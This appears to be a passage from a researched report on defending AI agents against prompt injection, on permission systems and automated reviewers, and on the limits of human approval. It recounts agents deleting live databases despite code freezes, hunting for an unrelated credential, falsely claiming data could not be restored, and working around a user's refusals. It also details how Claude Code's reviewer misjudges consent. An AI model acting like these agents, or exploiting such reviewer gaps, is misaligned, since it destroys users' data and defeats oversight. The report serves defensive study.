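The email could still supply the wrong address. In 2023, Willison proposed using two separate models, but he acknowledges that his design did not deal with this problem. CaMeL addresses it by running the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program tries to send the reminder, these records show that the address came from an untrusted email. The message goes out if the address is already on a trusted list. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

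*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without CaMeL, in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate test based on AgentDojo, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The researchers had not switched on any rules about where data may go, so these figures measure only the effect of protecting the plan. Adding such rules would probably block more attacks and more legitimate work.

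The average combines very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company using GPT-5.5 could still benefit from CaMeL, despite the useful work it would give up, because Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the test may lack strong enough attacks. They cite a larger exercise in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks in the test, perhaps because they resembled an attack, so it may be less safe in ordinary use than its result suggests. CaMeL's advantage is that it protects the plan without relying on the model to resist persuasion.

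CaMeL did less well in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence and adapted CaMeL's published code to the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for the rival. An undefended agent would also have failed some of those tasks, so CaMeL may not have caused all 68 failures. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences, partly because CaMeL has to write a whole program where another agent would choose its next tool.

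### Recovering the lost usefulness

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers usually evaluate label-based defences unfairly, by comparing a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything. In practice, many companies would make a person approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions. Labels can show that some of those actions are safe, so nobody has to approve them. This benefits only companies that would otherwise have asked for approval.

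The PRUDENTIA agent adds to FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules, so that the model can avoid plans that would break them. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the email is malicious, the user has approved everything that follows from it.

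An agent that reads something untrusted may also lose the ability to take the actions it needs to finish its task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent open a temporary branch of its work, read the material there and return only an answer in a fixed format, so the main session keeps its permissions. APPA also accepts unlabelled tools. It marks their output as unknown and blocks an action that depends on the missing label unless an approved procedure can supply one. In simulated office work and security tests, agents with APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

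CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before anything runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeLoT looks for any path through the plan that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planning model, which can then add the missing approval step. The method simplifies loops in the program, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

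CaMeL protects each agent separately, but one agent's message to another can mix trusted instructions with untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to send the two separately and keep the labels attached. No attack in their test succeeded against the extension, but it reduced the share of work completed on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

### What labels cannot do

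Some useful tasks require an agent to follow instructions in a document. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are of this kind, and FIDES blocks most of them by design. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks as ones in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A better model will not remove this obstacle, because someone still has to decide whether the agent should follow the document's instructions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers who accept this loss of capability and recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

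Labelling also takes work, because someone has to decide who may read each kind of record and which sources to trust, then write the rules and keep them up to date. For CaMeL, someone must also describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any output. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

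One set of rules will not suit everyone. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, but would still be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport. CaMeL and FIDES each apply a single policy to all users. Systems that let users set labels often let them label their own requests but not outside data or tools.

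Permitted data can also reveal facts that nobody meant to disclose. An assistant with access to Maria's calendar, location, contacts and email might work out that she is looking for another job, even if no single source shows this. Surapani and colleagues point out that limits on each tool do not prevent this, and that the ability to combine sources is much of what makes an assistant useful. Lenders face a similar problem when other data reveals characteristics they are not allowed to use. Labels help by restricting who may receive a conclusion drawn from several sources, but they don't stop the agent from drawing it.

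The agent's actions can also reveal private information. If it contacts a lawyer only when it finds a certain kind of email, anyone who sees it do so learns something about Maria's mail. FIDES restricts what the agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from the order of its actions. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter standard because it would essentially bar an agent from taking any action an outsider could observe once it had read anything secret.

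Finally, untrusted text can mislead people even when the agent works as intended. One of the emails about Maria's project might cause the second model to produce an empty or false summary. The agent would still send it to Tom, as Maria asked, without leaking any secrets. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among three gaps in CaMeL's protection. A developer could also allow only trusted text in message bodies, but then the agent could not summarise mail from outsiders. Without that rule, Tom needs to know that the summary came from untrusted emails and to check the originals before acting on it.

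## How are action permissions granted and enforced?

An agent that has read a malicious email can do only as much harm as its permissions allow. Companies can set those permissions with a short list of rules, a sealed environment, a limited credential or a second model that judges each action. Simpler methods are easier to predict, but more elaborate methods take more account of what the user wanted.

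### Allow, ask and deny

The simplest method is a list of rules, each covering one kind of action. A software developer might let a coding agent run the project's tests, forbid it from publishing code, and require it to ask before taking any other action.

These rules match the wording of a command, which can be a poor guide to what the command does. For example, Claude Code users can allow any command that starts with "python", the name of a programming language. A Python program can do almost anything on the computer, so this rule in effect allows almost everything.

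Many users have granted broad standing permissions of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages that amount to the same thing. It is unclear whether those two percentages refer to all users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all users, nearly half had allowed almost everything; if only to those with a rule, about a quarter had. The practice was spreading by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

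Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These choices spare users interruptions immediately, but any harm comes later.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can affect, whatever command started it. If a coding agent's sandbox allows writing only to the project folder, a Python program the agent runs can't delete the user's photographs in another folder, even if the user has allowed every Python command.

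OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with approvals. The sandbox determines where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which files remain protected. Codex must request approval to do anything outside those limits. The user can approve just that action, or all actions of the same type for the rest of the session.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. An agent that publishes a website, for example, has to connect to the company hosting it. Once that connection is open, an ordinary sandbox can't control what happens at the other end. It can block an agent from contacting a bank, but if it allows contact, it can't permit a €50 payment while blocking one of €50,000.

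### Limited credentials

An agent's credential determines what the agent can do on an outside service. The service checks the credential on its own computers, where the agent cannot tamper with the check.

Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers four kinds of access, which Abdelwahab describes on its behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An account token works on everything the customer has. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it, such as the test version. OAuth lets another company's application act for a user with only the permissions the user has granted.

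Credentials can also expire. A token that lasts an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file a month later. Railway's connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. But expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token during the task it was meant for.

### Permissions for each task

Employees usually keep the same access from one task to the next because working out new permissions each time would take too long. But an AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and predict which permissions the agent will need.

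*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a system that grants an agent a permission only if it passes three checks. The agent's department must be entitled to the permission. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, must predict from the task description that the agent will need it. The permission must also not form a forbidden pair with another one. For example, an agent that reads the company database may not also send web requests, because it could then send the data to a stranger. Data analysts are exempt from this rule because their work requires both.

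Noyan used 600 invented tasks at an imaginary company, keeping 100 for the test. The company had 15 permissions, which Noyan weighted by danger, with four at 3, eight at 2 and three at 1. An agent holding all 15 would therefore score 31. Department limits alone cut that score by 27.9% on average, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The measure counts every permission removed, including those the agent needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks, and the department limits raised the number to 23. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and on average at least 90% of the grants of each permission should be necessary. No version of the system met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model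 than the classifier, withheld a necessary permission in 11 tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42, while the classifier at similar settings granted an unnecessary one in 23.

A company could let the agent ask a person for any missing permission, but on these figures the agent would have to ask in about one task in five. The classifier also relies on the task description, so if an attacker can alter it, the classifier will grant whatever permissions the altered task requires.

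The rules forbidding an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions made no difference while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair. Noyan therefore suggests letting an agent hold both permissions and blocking the second only after the agent has used the first. That rule seems better, but Noyan has not yet tested it.

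### Authority passed to sub-agents

An agent can split a large job among sub-agents. If the agent shares its own credential with them, a sub-agent misled by a malicious web page can do everything the main agent could. A sub-agent that compares suppliers' prices, for example, needs web access but not permission to make payments. In some older computer systems, a program that held a credential could pass on a narrower version of it. Noyan argues that nobody should trust an AI agent to do this narrowing, and that a program outside the agent should decide which permissions each task requires.

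A sub-agent with a narrow credential may still do work that the user never wanted. In Claude Code, the main agent's instruction appears to the sub-agent as if it came from the user. If the main agent decides by itself to delete some files and delegates the job, anyone who looked only at the sub-agent's record would think the user had asked for the deletion.

Anthropic checks the instruction to a sub-agent before the sub-agent receives it, and can block the delegation at that point. A second check covers everything the sub-agent did, because it may have read a prompt injection along the way. This check only attaches a warning to the results.

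### What the products lack

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, and tried the settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They assessed whether each proposal required little effort from users, defined rules precisely, and enforced them in a way that gave the same result every time. Every proposal addressed at least one of these goals, but none fully achieved all three. Twelve tried to reduce users' effort, for example by predicting a suitable policy from the request. Only six of the 21 clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later.

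The commercial agents generally did better at letting users change their minds, but they had other problems.

| Agent | How users control its actions | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each type of action | It created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Approval requests during the work | Users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder from within the app |
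| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval requests for every action that needs permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail, which needed permission in chat mode |
| Codex | Approval requests, or an optional automated reviewer | Users could not turn the reviewer on for some tools and off for others |

The Claude chatbot's problem is the most worrying, because the setting did not work as its name implied. Michael and Roesner reproduced the problem at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. An unwanted draft does little harm, but users could prevent it only by blocking the tool entirely. Companies update these products often, so some of the problems may no longer exist.

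Michael and Roesner complain more broadly that companies make users choose between constant approval requests and an automated reviewer they can barely see or control. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person. Anthropic has published unusually detailed information about the one in Claude Code.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the reviewer. It divides them into three tiers:

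1. The runtime allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. It also follows the user's own rules, except that it suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command.
2. The runtime allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps a history of changes.
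3. The reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete something might have written that the user had already approved it, even if this was false. Auto mode also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of web pages, because they may contain prompt injections. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

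The reviewer loses some information as a result. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic accepted this loss after testing two alternatives. A reviewer that also saw the explanations and results was worse at recognising actions that exceeded the user's request. A reviewer that saw only the actions the agent requested missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

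Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. The reviewer must also judge a command by its effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer examines the program. The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, turning off logs, searching for credentials and changing the agent's own permissions. Users can edit these rules, add exceptions and list the services they trust.

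The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the model allows the action, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the model reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning adds little computation overall.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

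| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 52 real cases in which the agent overreached | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from about one in 12 to one in 250, but it also let through more than twice as many harmful actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample is not random and leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

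In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program). The agent tried to overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't mentioned, and the reviewer treated the request as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

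When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer method. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running where nobody can answer, it shuts down.

This limit matters because repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets through, as they do with filters for prompt injections. The risk probably grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, because a reviewer that detects the first attempt will often detect similar ones.

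### What changed by October 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the reviewer more information about the consequences of an action. When the agent is about to publish code, for example, this information includes whether the destination is public or private. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a program, it includes what the user would lose. Anthropic also instructed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action must run the command personally or leave auto mode.

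Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to make the improvements, but the reviewer also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

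These results do not show that the earlier 17% miss rate has fallen, because Apollo tested deliberate attacks, whereas the 52 cases involved agents that were trying to help and went too far. The reviewer's main weakness in those cases was misjudging consent, which a test built around malicious actions may barely measure.

Anthropic has nevertheless greatly widened the use of auto mode. In March, it recommended the feature mainly to people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and said it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. On 14 August, after a study in which the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on several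 of those plans. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How Codex differs

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Most of its actions run inside the sandbox without review, and only those that would cross the boundary go to its automated reviewer, Auto-review. OpenAI reports that this makes Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often than it does with manual approval. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before they teach the reviewer to approve more. This is sensible because a sandbox boundary applies the same way every time.

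The reviewer looks for four kinds of harm: leaking data, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage. It also assigns each action one of four risk levels, according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026). Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but OpenAI says the reviewer may refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of decision. Codex, like Claude Code, stops after repeated refusals.

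Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, so it rarely interrupts the work. However, a reviewer that approved nearly everything, including harmful actions, could have the same approval rate. To measure safety, OpenAI used partly artificial examples because its employees' use of Codex contained too few dangerous situations.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare how well three Claude models in auto mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using the versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

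The difference between the products came mostly from the models, so this comparison is limited evidence about the two reviewers. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so its reviewer had very few successful attacks left to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's reviewer prevented more than two thirds of those. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out some of the protections in each company's browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

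### Replit, July 2025

In some of the best-known accidents, agents used working credentials and there was no outside attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted a database containing records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to make changes. After some of its database queries returned no results, it ran commands that destroyed the data.

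The agent already had direct access to the live database because Replit used one database for both development and the public application. Lemkin had assumed they were separate. SaaStr's account does not suggest that the agent found or stole a credential.

The agent could not have deleted the live data if the development and live databases had been separate and its credential had worked only on the development one. It could still have disobeyed the freeze and deleted its test data. Replit soon separated the databases this way. According to Replit, the setting that tells a program which database to use now points to the development database during an agent's session, and the published application has its own database.

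Replit also introduced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without letting the agent make them. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze. To enforce one, Replit would have to withdraw the agent's permission to edit until the freeze ended.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it anyway. The Stack reported that Replit had already documented its restore function, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. People who rely on backups should therefore know how to restore them without asking the agent.

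### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single command.

According to a public post by PocketOS's founder, Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working on the test version of the software when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, on Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

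Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. He complained that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. Both agree that the token the agent used had far more power than its purpose required.

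Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the accident. According to Abdelwahab, workspace and project tokens limit where they can be used but not which operations they permit. If Crane had needed to manage domains for the live service, even a token for that service alone might have let the agent delete its database. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have stopped the deletion.

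The agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version. This statement, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake can give a plausible account that is wrong. The accident does show that the instructions could not replace a limit on the token.

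Claude Code's reviewer has a rule against searching for unused credentials, which Anthropic wrote with similar incidents in mind. The rule might have stopped a Claude Code agent from doing the same thing. But the reviewer sometimes misses harmful actions, so it should not be the only protection for a company's live database.

The deletion also made PocketOS's backups on Railway appear to be gone. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, while customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. It had already given users 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

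### Harmless permissions that add up

The PocketOS agent could read files and send requests over the internet, and coding agents often need to do both. Neither permission by itself would let an agent delete a database, but the two combined with the forgotten token allowed this one to do so.

Parisel argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) that least privilege is not enough when several agents work together. Parisel's "least autonomy" also accounts for what an agent could achieve through other agents it can influence. One agent may influence another by writing to a file the other reads or by sending it a message. Parisel assumes that messages allow influence in both directions, because even a sub-agent's reply may contain a prompt injection.

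The power to approve requests is especially easy to overlook. Suppose the furniture maker adds an agent that handles requests for access to company files. This agent cannot open the payroll files, so a review of who can read them would not include it. But if it can approve another agent's request to open them, anyone who can mislead it may be able to get the payroll data. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests the release of some material and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding. The first agent can therefore influence the decision on its own request, even though neither agent has an obviously dangerous permission.

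Parisel proposes a way to find such combinations before anyone turns the agents on. It starts by measuring how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the number of levels between the top of the company and the lowest unit that contains both resources. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's imaginary company, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is one level below the top. For one sensitive resource in finance and another in engineering, D = 1 and F = 1.75, so d = 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources in the same finance office have D = 3, so d is only about 0.014.

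The method then checks each pair of agents that share a file or exchange messages. If they share a file, it finds the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they exchange messages, it makes the same comparison across all their actions. It links the first agent to the second if the distance reaches a threshold the company chose. It follows these links to find every action that an agent might bring about through others.

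The method then flags any agent that can influence whoever approves its access or any agent whose access it approves. It also flags linked agents whose combined powers span areas the company wants to keep separate, such as financial controls and live software. In the release request example, the distance from the first agent to the second is 0.22, which just reaches Parisel's threshold, so the method flags the pair.

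The threshold can miss dangerous combinations of permissions when the agents' resources are close together. Suppose one of the furniture maker's agents adds suppliers to the register and another approves payments to them. Together they could pay a fraudster, but if both work only with accounting files, the distance between their resources may be too small to create a link. Parisel leaves such local risks to ordinary permission checks. The company could lower the threshold, but it would then have to examine many more harmless links.

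Parisel demonstrates the method only on an imaginary company. The method flags combinations that could cause harm but doesn't estimate how likely that harm is. The calculations would be quick even for a company with 100 agents, but it would be harder to describe the company accurately, including every file that two agents share and every approval that gives another agent access. A company that had forgotten about a token in an old file, as PocketOS had, would probably leave it out of the description.

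## Do people who are asked to approve catch dangerous actions?

Requiring approval for an action protects a company only if the approver notices when something is wrong. In the earlier example of the unused folder, the reviewer caught 90% of harmful deletions, but that figure was an assumption. Anthropic published a measured figure in August 2026 that was far lower.

### The swapped command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

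They refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, which judged the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The totals that Anthropic published also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had checked everything the automated reviewer allowed, they would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Because the testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, a company that has a person check what an automated reviewer allows may gain less than it expects.

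The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length.

With more than 1,000 testers, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but the figure may not apply to developers working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk might look harder than testers who had nothing to lose. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so a developer with a deadline might be less careful than the testers were. Anthropic does not describe the testers' programming experience or list the commands, so some testers may have read a command without recognizing the danger. Better prompts might help those testers, but would do little for testers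 who never read the command.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to have randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and it does not say whether it did. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the result.

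Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

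### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate could also be high because few requests are harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The approval rate is worrying mainly because the experiment found that people also approve most dangerous requests.

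Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The same people are evidently willing to say no when the question interests them and comes before the work has begun. But the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions, since a developer may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem or is more complicated than necessary.

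### Is it still worth asking?

In the earlier rule for when to ask for approval, the assumed 90% catch rate prevented an average loss of $9.00 per request, at a cost of about $2.10. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the prevented loss falls to 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36, which is less than the cost. Testers early in a session would have prevented a loss of $1.70 per request, and those who had already answered 50 prompts would have prevented only $0.50.

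The company would still do better to refuse the deletion or keep a backup than to let the agent delete the folder unreviewed, since an unreviewed deletion causes an average loss of $10.00 and saves only about $5.00 in storage. If the other numbers stay the same, asking for approval is never the best choice at this catch rate. Allowing the deletion is best when the possible loss is below about $5,000, and refusing it is best above that. Asking would be the best choice for some sizes of loss only if the reviewer caught at least about 42% of harmful deletions.

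The $2 in this example pays for someone to look at the folder before answering. A click made by reflex, without looking, might cost a few cents. At that price, asking is better than allowing the deletion without review, but refusing is still better than both.

### Why people miss what they are shown

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied how people in aircraft cockpits and control rooms oversee automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two related failures. In complacency, people stop checking an automated system closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which leads people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

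Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They argued that attention is central to both. A developer who approves commands while thinking about a program is in the situation that produces complacency, because the program is the main task and the permission prompt interrupts it. After hundreds of harmless prompts, the developer also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

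Software practitioners also report approving agents' requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that permission requests defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, had the agent generate the code, tested that it ran and shipped it without reading it.

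These figures are self-reported, and respondents probably overstated how careful they were. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions on the subject may be overrepresented.

Practitioners' attention is selective as well as limited. Most check a request more carefully if it would write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or if they did not expect it (63.6%). These habits are sensible, but they work only if the danger is visible in the prompt. A request to run a harmful script with an ordinary name, for example, gives them no reason to check more carefully.

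Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool that learns from a user's past decisions can give an agent standing permission because the user wasn't paying attention. A user who has clicked "allow" 40 times may trust the agent, or may be tired or in a hurry, and this can happen if the tool treats those clicks as a preference.

Refusing a command also does not always prevent its result, because the agent can look for another way to achieve it unless an action permission rules out the result itself. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

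### Can an approval requirement do harm?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring approval can do harm, as well as waste time, if approvers miss most dangerous actions. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how officials should oversee algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

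The first of the argument's two steps is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. A decision no longer counts as "solely" automated if an official signs it, even if that official signs whatever the machine produces. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Many policies recommend explanations of an algorithm's output as an aid, but these can lead people to trust the output more even when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in 1983. Organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to catch the machine's mistakes, which is harder than the original task.

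The second step is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt and protects those who chose it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that must not change any.

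Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had been careless, but the chief and the companies had chosen the system, and the officers' part in the decision gave them someone else to blame. A software company could likewise blame a customer who clicked "approve" before an agent deleted the database.

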